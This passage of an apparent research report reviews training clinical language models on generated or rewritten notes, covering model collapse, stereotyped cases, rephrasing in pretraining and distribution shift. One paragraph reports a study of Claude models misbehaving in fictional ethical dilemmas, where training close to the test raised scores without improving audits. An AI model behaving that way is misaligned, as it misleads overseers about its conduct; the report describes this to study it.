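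The comparison of clients' needs is harder to interpret because its flaws bias the result in opposite directions. The real training set was 16 times as large, which favors the real notes, but the labels favor the generated ones. A model assigned the "correct" need to each real note, and Lin and colleagues used the same model's output to decide what to put in the generated notes, so the labels and the generated notes could share the model's mistakes. To check this, one of the researchers labeled 250 real notes by hand. On these labels, training on generated notes achieved 84 percent of the score from training on real notes, close to the 83 percent in the main test, so shared mistakes probably don't explain much of the result. But the hand labels matched the model's only 69 percent of the time. Many of the labels used for training on real notes were therefore doubtful, and better labels might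 widen the gap.

The table also makes the one-line prompts look worse than they are. With 162 notes of each kind, notes from sampled facts scored 0.295 and notes from one-line prompts scored 0.269, a small advantage that was consistent across ten ways of dividing the data. Most of the difference between 0.438 and 0.267 therefore comes from having about twelve times as many notes.

### Why some tasks transfer better

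The answer in a seizure letter usually depends on a sentence or two, and Gan and colleagues built their training set around the ways a doctor might write those sentences. They included letters that gave no usable frequency, which was important because "unknown" was the right answer for 163 of the 300 real test letters.

The lung cancer records had no such variety. Doctors stage a tumor by its size and local spread, whether it has reached nearby lymph nodes, and whether it has spread to distant organs. Challa and colleagues combined these into 32 types of patient and generated each type equally often, so half of the generated patients had distant spread, while most of the real patients had none. The balanced set of chest-pain callers had the same problem. Every generated record also had to state all three parts of the stage, so the model got no practice with reports that leave one out.

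Without any checks, 20 percent of the generated records broke the official staging rules, for example by combining distant spread with an early stage. Removing the faulty records made no clear difference to the model's performance on real lung cancer reports, but Challa and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, so they can't rule out a modest benefit. They attribute the poor transfer to real reports mainly to the narrow range of the generated text.

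Oddly, a model trained on made-up lung cancer cases did better on other cancers than on lung cancer. The lung cancer reports it was tested on may simply be harder. Training the same model on real reports would have shown whether they were.

Generated histories seem to be less realistic than generated single notes. Lin and colleagues described each client by a set of features and counted how many real clients had a generated client with similar features. For clients with several notes, 54 generated histories covered 4.3 percent of the real ones, while 54 randomly chosen real histories covered 18.6 percent. For clients with a single note, the figures were much closer, at 26.3 and 31.7 percent. The notes in a history have to be consistent with each other, so a housing application in March has to fit an eviction in June. Predicting a client's main need from one note doesn't test that consistency,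 so a score of 0.438 on that task is little guide to how well a model would predict what happens to the client next.

### Too many typical patients

Generated cases tend to leave out whatever is unusual, even when the developer tries to prevent it. Songsiritat matched most of the common reasons for seeing a doctor to within one or two percentage points of their real frequency. But complaints outside the named categories make up 40.4 percent of the real total and only 28.1 percent of the generated one. Songsiritat says this was deliberate, to make room for conditions in the curriculum. Even so, a model trained on the notes would get less practice with the miscellaneous problems that fill much of a family doctor's day. Songsiritat also leaves rare diseases for later work.

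Quality checks can make the problem worse. Gan and colleagues had GPT-5 work out the seizure frequency from each finished letter, and kept the letter only if the answer matched the intended label. In an early trial, this removed about a tenth of the letters, mostly the complicated ones. Some of those were surely faulty, but others may have been correct and hard to read, as real letters often are. Giving GPT-5 worked explanations for the hard cases saved some of these letters. Apartsin and Aperstein also warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the generator may approve its errors.

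Made-up cases can also be too typical because they repeat stereotypes about patients. Lin and colleagues cite work by Ducel and colleagues (2025) on clinical cases generated in French, which found that language models make up too many male patients when the prompt doesn't specify a sex. This could affect care. Suppose 500 women and 500 men go to hospital with chest pain, and 80 of the women and 120 of the men are having heart attacks. The risk is 16 percent for women and 24 percent for men. If a generator keeps the same numbers of women, men and heart attacks, but makes 180 of the 200 heart attack patients men, the risk in the training data becomes 4 percent for women and 36 percent for men. A model that knows only a patient's sex and recommends a blood test whenever the risk exceeds 10 percent would recommend it for both sexes if trained on the real cases, but only for men if trained on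 the generated ones.

In Challa and colleagues' records, the language models made up details of social disadvantage. The automatic checks covered staging and vocabulary but did not test whether those details followed stereotypes, so Challa and colleagues advise against using such records to study inequality.

Repetition is easier to notice in Gan and colleagues' 15,000 letters, which amount to about 1,500 versions of each of the ten originals. Going from 500 letters to 5,000 raised one model's score from 0.71 to 0.78, but going to 15,000 added only another 0.01. Gan and colleagues suggest that the small number of originals limited the gain. Two neurologists who read a mixture of 60 real and generated letters recognized every real one. They found the generated letters too thorough, too neatly organized and full of examinations that British epilepsy clinics rarely do.

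Polish isn't a reliable sign that a note was generated, though. When Lin and colleagues showed eight social workers a generated note of only 73 words, seven thought it was real. Their generated notes were also less repetitive than real ones in that consecutive sentences were less likely to serve the same purpose, such as reporting what the client said.

### Training on the output of earlier models

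Hospitals already use language models to draft notes, and those notes may end up in the training data of later models. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeating this over several rounds in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real medical text and had it generate a new set. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on only the generated set, and repeated the process. Because each round began with a fresh copy, any damage could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

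The table shows the result for 790 notes from several medical specialties, using GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards.

| Notes | Different words | Different medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 18,970 | 656 |
| Generated, round 1 | 18,258 | 464 |
| Generated, round 2 | 10,988 | 379 |
| Generated, round 3 | 7,494 | 303 |
| Generated, round 4 | 5,850 | 222 |

The first round of generation lost only 4 percent of the words but 29 percent of the medical terms. Each later round lost another 18 to 27 percent of the terms that remained. The first round was therefore about as harmful as any later one, and the severe loss, which researchers call model collapse, came from repeating the process.

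Even a perfect model would lose some findings by chance. Suppose one report in 1,000 mentions a collapsed lung, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 1,000 new reports. The probability that none of them mentions it is 37 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The next model would then have no examples to learn from, and the finding would not reappear. After four rounds, the probability that it has disappeared is 69 percent. For a finding in one report out of 20, the probability is practically zero. Real models speed up this loss by favoring likely wording. In He and colleagues' largest text experiment, with 216,307 chest X-ray reports, masses, nodules and fractures were absent from the sample of fourth-round reports they checked.

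A larger model, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, failed in a different way when He and colleagues used it on 1,000 glaucoma records. The vocabulary more than tripled because irrelevant text got into the records, while terms for the different types of glaucoma fell by 79 percent. A developer who measured variety by counting distinct words would have wrongly concluded that the records were improving.

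### False reassurance

He and colleagues also trained a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Every round used the same 9,781 real images, but the model learned from the reports written in the previous round. By the fourth round, fewer than 1 percent of its reports were distinct. The rate of false reassurance, where the model reported "no acute findings" for patients who had a critical finding, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent.

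The final model may have falsely reassured more than 40 percent of seriously ill patients. It called about 95 percent of the X-rays normal, and its detection of critical findings fell from 80 to 8 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with a false reassurance rate of only 40 percent among the seriously ill, but they fit if the 40 percent is a share of all reports, including those on healthy people. In that case, the model falsely reassured nearly all the seriously ill patients.

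Other figures in the paper contradict each other. He and colleagues report that the final model found a collapsed lung in 95.2 percent of X-rays and that it called 95.2 percent normal. Their software may have counted the phrase "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) as a finding. In another of their analyses, detection of the condition fell from 82 to 30 percent. The evidence is more consistent for edema and an enlarged heart, which almost vanished from the reports in both analyses. Neither is rare, so by the end the loop had removed common findings as well.

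Two physicians also found a decline when they corrected discharge summaries for 25 patients, with one summary per patient from each of four models. They had to change 57 percent of the text from the first model, which had trained on real summaries, and 65 percent from the second, which had trained on the first model's output, though that difference could be due to chance. They had to change about 88 percent of the text from the third and fourth models.

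This test was deliberately extreme, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital is unlikely to train a model only on the previous model's output, and doctors correct some of what language models draft. The experiment shows how the damage builds up, but not how fast it would in practice.

Two differences in method may reconcile this result with Ansari's finding that rewriting radiology reports once did no more harm to rare conditions than to common ones. First, Ansari's model produced one new report for each original, so the number of patients with a rare condition couldn't change much, however badly the model described them. A model that makes up reports has to produce the rare condition unprompted. Second, Ansari never retrained the model on its own reports. The X-ray experiment suggests that retraining matters, because its model had a real image of every patient and still stopped reporting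 what was wrong with them. Rare conditions might well suffer most if a developer trained a model on Ansari's rewritten reports, had it rewrite more and repeated the process, but neither study tested this.

### Keeping real cases in the mixture

One remedy is to add real cases, which can restore findings that have disappeared from the generated text. He et al. tried this with GPT-2 and 5,000 chest X-ray reports per round. They also tried generating more text, and tried a filter that kept the generated reports most similar to real ones and favored unusual real reports.

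The table shows the results after four rounds. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point in a text, so a lower figure means the model predicts real reports better. At the start, perplexity was about 5.4 and the reports contained 6,025 different words.

| Training text in each round | Different words generated | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|---|
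| Generated only | 62 | 211.5 |
| Generated only, growing to 25,000 reports | 84 | 346.6 |
| 25 percent real | 43 | 8.2 |
| 25 percent real, with filtering | 93 | 8.1 |

More generated text didn't help. He and colleagues say it made the collapse worse, but the perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference between the first two rows may be noise.

Adding real reports greatly lowered perplexity, which fell further to 6.8 when half the text was real and to 6.2 when three-quarters was. But at 25 percent, real reports did not increase the variety of what the model wrote. This is possible because the two columns measure different abilities. A model can learn from the real quarter that an unusual sentence is plausible and still almost always write the standard sentences that fill the other three-quarters.

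Filtering doubled the vocabulary, but a model that uses 93 different words still can't describe the range of problems on a chest X-ray. The tests also measured vocabulary and perplexity, not missed diagnoses. So He and colleagues go too far, for text, when they conclude that only filtering combined with real data preserved diagnostic integrity. The combination worked better for generated X-ray images, where a filtered mixture with 25 percent real images had almost the quality of an unfiltered one with 50 percent. He and colleagues suggest that at least 50 to 75 percent of the data may need to be real, though they expect the right share to vary.

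Results are better when developers add generated cases to real ones only once. In the project from Apartsin and Aperstein's survey that used real test questions, reviewers had labeled 5,000 questions that people asked online about their medicines. The developers knew that too few of these were critical, so they had GPT-4.1 write more critical ones for training. Macro-F1 on real questions then rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

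When Fatehi and colleagues added their generated notes to 100 real ones for training, the accuracy of a model that sorts paragraphs into the standard sections of a note rose from 79 to 97 percent. The generated notes all had those sections, so they were well suited to this task. On a harder task, predicting which procedures a hospital would bill for, F1 rose only from 0.05 to 0.10. They don't report results for a model trained on generated notes alone, so it's unclear whether the 100 real notes were needed.

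Developers can't apply a rule about the share of real cases unless they know which cases are real. According to a figure that He and colleagues cite, 31.5 percent of American hospitals already use generative AI in clinical work, and an AI-drafted note looks much like any other once it is in the record. He and colleagues recommend permanently marking AI-generated text in patients' records so that developers can identify it when they train the next model.

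## When removing surface detail helps a model learn

So far, this report has mostly treated lost detail as a drawback that developers accept in exchange for privacy, volume or tidy text. But removing detail on purpose may also help a model learn. Cases that call for the same decision differ in names, wording, layout and incidental facts. A model that learns from a limited number of cases picks up accidental patterns in these features, such as one doctor's favorite abbreviation. Removing the features leaves only the structure of the case to learn from, so the model should do better on new cases that look different. The physicists in the 1981 sorting experiment seem to have worked this way, since they ignored the pulleys and inclined planes and focused on the conservation of energy.

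Many details that matter vary among cases with the same right answer, just as surface details do. Heart attack patients can differ in age by fifty years, but a doctor still needs to know a patient's age. A developer therefore can't tell the two kinds of detail apart by looking only at cases with the same right answer. If every valley fever patient in a training set comes from Bakersfield, the city seems irrelevant until the developer compares them with pneumonia patients from Boston.

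Whether a model will learn accidental patterns depends on what produced them. Suppose a developer has notes on ten patients, five of whom needed the valley fever test, and each note has 1,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to the disease, such as whether the writer used a semicolon. If each feature independently has a 50% chance of appearing in each note, it has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about two of the 1,000 will do so. Adding cases soon removes such coincidences, and with 20 patients the expected number falls to 0.002.

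Training on more notes from the same hospital doesn't stop a model from relying on doctors' writing habits. Suppose a hospital's lung specialist orders most of the valley fever tests and writes "CXR" for chest X-ray, while the other doctors write "chest film". Of 50 notes on patients who were tested, 45 contain "CXR", and so do 5 of 50 notes on patients who weren't. A model that relied only on "CXR" would be right 90 percent of the time at this hospital, however many of its notes the model learned from. At a hospital where everyone writes "CXR", it would recommend the test for every patient.

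### Removing a detail or varying it

The developer could delete both phrases from the training notes. The model then can't learn the false pattern, but it also gets no practice at ignoring the phrases, which will still appear in the raw notes it receives later. Deleting them also wouldn't remove any association with "CXR" that the model had already learned in earlier training.

Alternatively, the developer could add a second copy of each note that uses the other phrase. Of the 200 notes, 100 now contain "CXR", and exactly half of those led to the test. The phrase no longer predicts the test, so the model can learn to ignore it, which it couldn't do if the phrasing never varied.

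Varying a detail teaches a model to ignore it, whether or not the detail matters. De-identification software that replaces Bakersfield with Eureka treats the city the same way the developer treated "CXR". So the developer still has to know which details are superficial, and the argument for abstraction doesn't show how to identify them.

In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of damaging text while training a 7-billion-parameter model to learn facts from technical manuals, company descriptions and Wikipedia. On each pass through a document, a program replaced a new selection of words, and the model still had to predict the original next word. When the replacements were random words, the model later answered 27.7 percent of questions about the documents correctly, compared with 17.6 percent after ordinary training. Blanking out random words gave 25.9 percent.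 Blanking out informative keywords gave only 19.6 percent and did worse than ordinary training on two of the four document collections.

Pulivarthi and colleagues think the changes work because the model never gets the same input twice, so it can't memorize accidental sequences of words. The weak result for keywords fits the idea that variation should leave whatever carries the information unchanged, though the keyword method probably also changed fewer words. The experiment doesn't compare variation with permanent removal, because even the blanks moved between passes. Recalling a fact from a manual is also simpler than deciding what to do about a patient.

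### Information a limited reader can use

Rewriting a case can make its information easier for a model to use, even though the rewrite can't contain more information about the answer than the original unless someone leaks it. This limit comes from the data processing inequality, which assumes a reader who makes perfect use of the text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains everything in the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message makes that information usable without adding any facts.

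They define usable information relative to a set V of predictors, such as all the models a developer could afford to run:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average uncertainty about the answer Y that any predictor in V can reach with the text X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest any of them can reach without it. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

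Suppose a very simple program can check only whether each of the invented effusion reports contains the word "effusion". All 1,000 do, including the 400 that say "no effusion", so the check can't distinguish between patients. The program's best guess is that nobody has an effusion, which is right for 552 patients. If a rewriter changes "no effusion" to "clear", the program can separate the 400 patients whose reports said "no effusion" from the other 600. Only 8 of the 400 have an effusion, compared with 440 of the 600. The program's accuracy rises from 55.2 to 83.2 percent, and its usable information rises from 0 to 0.43 bits.

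A reader who understands the word "no" gains nothing from this change. That reader could get 0.55 bits from the original reports and still gets 0.55, because "clear" and "no effusion" pick out the same 400 patients. Without leakage, 0.55 bits is also the most that any rewriting could give the simple program, since rewriting can only bring a weak reader closer to what an ideal reader gets from the original.

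This explains how GPT-4o's edits could help a program find symptoms in neurology notes without adding any information about the patients. It also means the benefit depends on the model, since a large one that can already interpret "RLL opacity" gains little from having it spelled out.

A rewriter can also help by adding general knowledge. If it changes "azithro" to "azithromycin, an antibiotic that does not work against fungi", the added fact isn't about this patient, and an ideal reader would already know it, but a small model may not have learned it. When a strong model rewrites text for a weaker one, some of the improvement may therefore come from distillation, the transfer of the strong model's knowledge to the weaker one, rather than from removing surface detail.

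Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the idea from a single answer to everything a limited learner can take from a set of data. Their measure, epiplexity, is roughly the amount of reusable structure a model learns, excluding what it can only treat as noise. Epiplexity can rise when someone merely transforms or reorders the data. They point to AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. But they warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to it, which leaves a large gap in the theory for a developer with a specific decision in mind.

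### Rephrased text in pretraining

Most of the evidence that rewriting helps models comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), an influential early study, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on web pages mixed with question-and-answer versions of them. The model predicted a varied collection of other text better than models trained on twice as much real data.

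Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, to find out when synthetic text helps. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text was much better, and with large amounts of data, models trained on it reached the same quality of prediction 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on ordinary text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30 percent. Textbooks that a model generated from keywords did noticeably worse than web text when used alone.

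If tidying a text made its underlying structure easier to learn, models trained only on rephrased text should have done better. The test may have been slightly unfair to them, since they had to predict mostly ordinary text, in a style they hadn't trained on. The results from mixing rephrased and original text look more like evidence that variation helps, but they aren't a clean test of that either, because the mixtures didn't necessarily include both versions of each page.

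In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on real web documents together with rewrites of them. They started with only 164,000 documents, about 200 million tokens, and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each one up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. With 32 rewrites per document, the model's perplexity on new, unaltered web text fell from about 35 to 30. Matching this with real text alone would have taken an estimated 1.48 times as much of it, or nearly 300 million tokens. Further rewrites would probably have added little, because the improvement had leveled off.

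The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the originals 1,243, so the rewriter probably left out a good deal. This did little harm because the training data always included the originals. When Kim and colleagues joined all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", the figure rose from 1.48 to 1.64. In a smaller test, putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. They suspect that a model learns more from reconstructing a detailed text from a less detailed one than from the reverse. If they are right, an abstraction helps partly because it leaves out detail for the model to reconstruct.

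In their most effective method, the rewriter left the original text intact and inserted short explanations of how each part led to the next, which raised the figure to 1.80.

Llama 3.1 8B is much stronger than the model trained on its rewrites, so distillation could account for some of these gains. Kim and colleagues reply that a student model five times the size benefited more from the rewrites, which would be odd if the benefit came only from a stronger teacher. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings. These are good reasons to think distillation isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show how much of the 1.48 comes from distillation.

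### Faithful rewriting and good sources

Faithfulness to the source also matters in pretraining. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained a small rewriter with rewards for good prose, faithfulness to the source and text that the student model had not yet absorbed. In one setting with 0.8 billion tokens of real text, adding the rewrites was worth 5.2 times as much new text as repeating the original until the student stopped improving. Without the reward for faithfulness, this fell to 2.1 times.

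Before its additional training, the rewriter was faithful to the source only 34.8 percent of the time when it turned a document into questions and answers or a similar form. The full training raised this to 96.1 percent, while training without the faithfulness reward raised it only to 55.0 percent. These figures come from the same judge whose approval the training rewarded, so 96.1 percent is probably somewhat too high. A separate check of names in the text showed a smaller improvement.

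Dropping the reward for good prose reduced the benefit to 1.7 times, a larger drop than from removing the reward for faithfulness, so faithfulness isn't the only thing that matters. The harm from unfaithful rewriting is still notable, because errors should matter fairly little in general pretraining. A model can learn well from a billion sentences even if some are false, whereas a patient's note may mention the decisive fact only once.

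Rewriting also seems to do little for a poor source. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, gave two mainly English models further training on Portuguese web text. They compared pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational or scientific content with pages it had rated poorly. Another model rewrote both sets in four styles. Adding the rewrites raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points for the good pages and 0.5 for the poor ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

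The pattern did not hold for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, where unaltered poor pages, at their best, did as well as good pages with rewrites. Almeida and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of half a point mean little. The rewritten sets also contained about 40 billion tokens of distinct text, while the unaltered sets repeated the same 10 billion four times. Some of the 3.4 points may therefore come from more varied text rather than better prose.

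The larger model scored higher overall when rewrites were added to the unaltered good pages, but its score on general-knowledge questions fell from 48.2 to 44.8, which is a concern for anyone who wants to rewrite expert cases. Almeida and colleagues suggest that rewriting sometimes distorted facts.

### From general benchmarks to expert decisions

These studies judge a model mainly by how well it predicts text or answers general questions, and neither measures much of what a doctor needs. Consider an invented 200-word note in which one word, "possible", expresses the doctor's uncertainty. Loss, a common score for predictions, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. Suppose that rewriting the training data lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 on the other 199 words but raises it from 3 to 10 on "possible". The average still improves, from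 3.00 to 2.94, even though the probability the model gives to "possible" has dropped from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 22,000.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on loss and didn't assess highly specialized tasks. The other studies used general questions about subjects such as school science and common sense. A model that does better on these has probably become better at reading, which should help with medical notes too. But the results don't show that the rewritten text preserved the facts on which a particular decision depends, because a model could answer the questions without them.

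The nearest medical evidence comes from *Rephrasing Electronic Health Records for Pretraining Clinical Language Models* (Liu and Nguyen, 2024), an earlier study by two of the researchers who rephrased the MIMIC notes. They had four small models rephrase hospital discharge summaries. Adding the rephrased versions to the real summaries in a small model's training data made it better at predicting newer hospital notes. They also trained models for three medical language tasks. On one, judging whether one statement follows from another, the models scored 84.5 to 84.8 percent with the rephrased notes added, compared with 82.8 percent with added notes that ChatGPT had written without real notes to work from.

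For these three tasks, Liu and Nguyen don't report a model trained on the same real notes alone, so it isn't clear how much the rephrased notes contributed. They also asked the rephrasing models to explain medical terms. The explanations tended to make the student worse at predicting real notes but gave it the highest score on the statement task, so adding even general knowledge doesn't always help.

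None of the three tasks was a decision about a patient, and Liu and Nguyen say that someone still needed to check whether rephrasing had subtly changed the clinical meaning. When the team checked in 2026, rephrased notes lowered diagnosis-coding scores when they replaced the originals, but helped with rare codes when added to them. This fits the pretraining results. A developer who has the originals can cheaply supplement them with rephrased versions, but the evidence that rephrased versions can replace the originals is much weaker.

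### New names and numbers in old problems

School mathematics offers a cleaner test of the argument because a researcher can change a problem's surface details and know the new answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. One likely reason for the drop is that some of the original problems were in the models' training data.

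They also treat the variation between the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. For one model, scores on the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with an 80 percent chance of solving each problem would typically show a gap of about 18 points across 50 sets of 100 problems by luck alone.

Adding irrelevant remarks to problems lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Such remarks lowered one model's accuracy by more than 65 percent, and showing models how to solve the same problem without the remark generally didn't help.

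Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems that contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, leaving irrelevant detail out of the training cases caused the failure. A model trained only on relevant facts may learn to use every fact it is given. A vignette writer who leaves out whatever would distract a student may be teaching a model the same habit, and unedited hospital notes contain many irrelevant details.

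All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the paper's conclusion that language models can't reason logically now looks wrong. The figures don't show how today's best models would do, but they are still relevant to hospitals that train small models on their own computers.

### Teaching the abstraction itself

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained small models to work out a problem's structure themselves. A program first replaces the numbers in a problem with labels but keeps the names and story, so "Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older" becomes "Li is [in0] and Jung is [in1] years older". The model then breaks the problem into smaller questions, lists the labeled facts each one needs, and writes equations such as out0 = in0 + in1. Ordinary software puts the numbers back and calculates the answer. Training rewarded the model for equations that gave the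 right answer and for equations close to the expected ones.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the weakest and strongest models tested. The first two columns use the 100 problems from Mirzadeh and colleagues, and the last two use a larger set of 1,319.

| Model and method | 100 originals | New names and numbers | 1,319 originals | With a distracting fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
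| 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary prompting | 38.0 | 34.0 | 42.4 | 22.7 |
| Same model, trained to abstract | 44.0 | 44.6 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| Same model, trained to give only the equations | 30.0 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, ordinary prompting | 95.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 76.3 |
| Same model, trained to abstract | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 82.3 |
| Same model, trained to give only the equations | 71.0 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 55.1 |

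Training in abstraction almost eliminated the drop in score when problems had new names and numbers. For the larger model, the drop shrank partly because its score on the original problems fell. Gao and colleagues think its earlier, higher score may have come from problems it had seen before. On the new versions, scores rose by 2.5 points for the larger model and 10.6 for the smaller one.

The rows for models that gave only the equations matter most for the argument about surface detail. These models received the same problems but had to write the equations without first working through the story in words. They did worse than with no special training. Gao and colleagues suggest that models have seen little multi-step reasoning in pure symbols, so they need ordinary language to get from the problem to the equations.

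Training answers that listed the smaller questions and the facts each one needed also helped the models ignore distracting facts. Without those lists, the larger model's score on problems with a distracting fact fell from 82.3 to 66.8, while its score on the original problems hardly changed.

For expert cases, this suggests leaving the raw note unchanged and putting the abstraction in the answer. A model could learn to read the Bakersfield note and write "lives where the fungus is common, no better six days after an antibiotic, X-ray shadow of uncertain cause" before recommending the test. It would then practice picking out the relevant facts. None of these studies tried this with medical notes, where it would be harder. Gao and colleagues could discard any training example whose equations gave the wrong answer, but there is no such automatic check for a list of medical facts.

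### Learning from unlike cases

Researchers have had a similar argument about human students. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2008), in *The Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math*, taught undergraduates a small system of mathematical rules, using either arbitrary symbols or concrete examples such as measuring cups. Those who learned from symbols were better at applying the rules to an unfamiliar game. De Bock and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. But when they added a test with a concrete setting, the students who had learned from the concrete example did better. Which examples worked best depended on what the students had to do next. A model in a hospital will have to read notes, so it may learn more from cases that keep their concrete detail.

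Training can also work when it doesn't closely resemble the final test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes attempts to stop older versions of Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on dilemmas much like the test raised the test score but brought no improvement in separate audits. Training on advising people about their own ethical problems, a quite different task, almost eliminated the misbehavior on the test. The advice presumably gave the model reasons it could apply elsewhere. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team cautioned that such training "often generalizes poorly", so the success may not be typical. It also concerned conduct, where one principle can cover very different situations, whereas a model couldn't work out from a general principle that valley fever is common in Bakersfield.

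## From tidy cases to raw inputs

A model that learned from rewritten cases may later be given a doctor's shorthand or a frightened patient's message. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. X now stands for whatever text the model receives. Covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of inputs, but not P(Y | X), the rule linking an input to the right answer. Conditional shift changes P(Y | X), so the same words go with a different probability of disease.

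Changing every "no effusion" to "clear" causes only covariate shift. A model trained on the rewritten cases will meet an unfamiliar phrase in the raw reports, but the phrases it knows will keep their meanings. Changing every "possible effusion" to "effusion" causes both kinds of shift, because it also changes what "effusion" means.

| Phrase | Share of rewritten reports | Probability of an effusion | Share of raw reports | Probability of an effusion |
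|---|---|---|---|---|
| "effusion" | 60% | 73% | 40% | 90% |
| "possible effusion" | 0% | – | 20% | 40% |
| "no effusion" | 40% | 2% | 40% | 2% |

A fifth of the raw reports contain a phrase that the model never saw in training. The model has also learned too low a probability for "effusion", so it would never recommend a procedure that is worthwhile only when that probability is above 80 percent.

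The conditional shift is harder to notice. A developer could find "possible effusion" by searching the raw reports for phrases missing from the training set, but that search would miss "effusion" because the training set already contains it. A large language model has probably learned from other text that "possible" expresses doubt, but it can't infer from that text how often the plain word is right at this particular hospital.

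### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do after such a change. Applied to rewritten cases, it reads

e_raw(h) ≤ e_rewritten(h) + D + λ

Here h is the trained model, and e is its error rate on each kind of text. Two models of the type the developer is using may disagree at different rates on rewritten and raw cases. D is the largest gap between those two rates for any such pair. The paper writes it as half of a distance called d_HΔH. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on rewritten and raw cases that any single model can reach.

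In the effusion example, the trained model is wrong on 16.8 percent of the rewritten reports. D is 20 percent, because two models that differ only over "possible effusion" never disagree on the rewritten reports but disagree on a fifth of the raw ones. The best model for both sets is wrong on 16.8 percent of the rewritten reports and 12.8 percent of the raw ones, so λ, their sum, is 29.6 percent. The theorem therefore guarantees an error of at most 66.4 percent on raw reports. The actual error is 12.8 or 16.8 percent, depending on how the model handles the unfamiliar phrase, so the guarantee is far too loose to predict it.

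It is more useful as a list of what to check. The developer already knows the error on rewritten cases. D doesn't depend on the right answers, so the developer can estimate it from unlabelled raw notes, for example by training a program to tell them from rewritten ones. If the program does this easily, D may be large. Estimating λ requires raw cases with known answers. Most of the 29.6 percent doesn't come from rewriting, since 25.6 points would remain if both sets were the original reports. The other 4 points come from the deleted hedges.

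### When the model has to ask

Raw inputs differ from vignettes in wording and also contain fewer of the facts. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this, built from 2,400 real hospital cases of four abdominal diseases. A model started with the patient's history and had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans. The models, from the Llama 2 generation, did worse than doctors. Their diagnoses also depended on the order in which they received the facts, which is clearly a surface detail.

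In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues turned 2,000 vignettes, most of them from questions for the American medical licensing exam, into conversations. One language model played the patient, answering from the vignette in everyday language, while the model under test asked questions until it was ready to diagnose. The researchers also tried two variations. In one, the model under test saw only the patient's opening statement. In the other, a language model condensed the finished conversation into a vignette-like paragraph, using only what the patient had revealed.

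The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses, with four answers to choose from and then with none.

| Model | Vignette | Conversation | Opening statement only | Conversation, summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 / 48.6 | 62.7 / 26.4 | 52.0 / 13.3 | 66.9 / 27.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 / 37.5 | 46.7 / 16.9 | 43.5 / 12.3 | 50.7 / 17.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7 / 22.2 | 42.6 / 6.6 | 44.8 / 5.6 | 51.3 / 5.6 |
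| Llama 2 7B | 39.5 / 16.9 | 31.9 / 6.6 | 30.4 / 6.5 | 33.5 / 8.1 |

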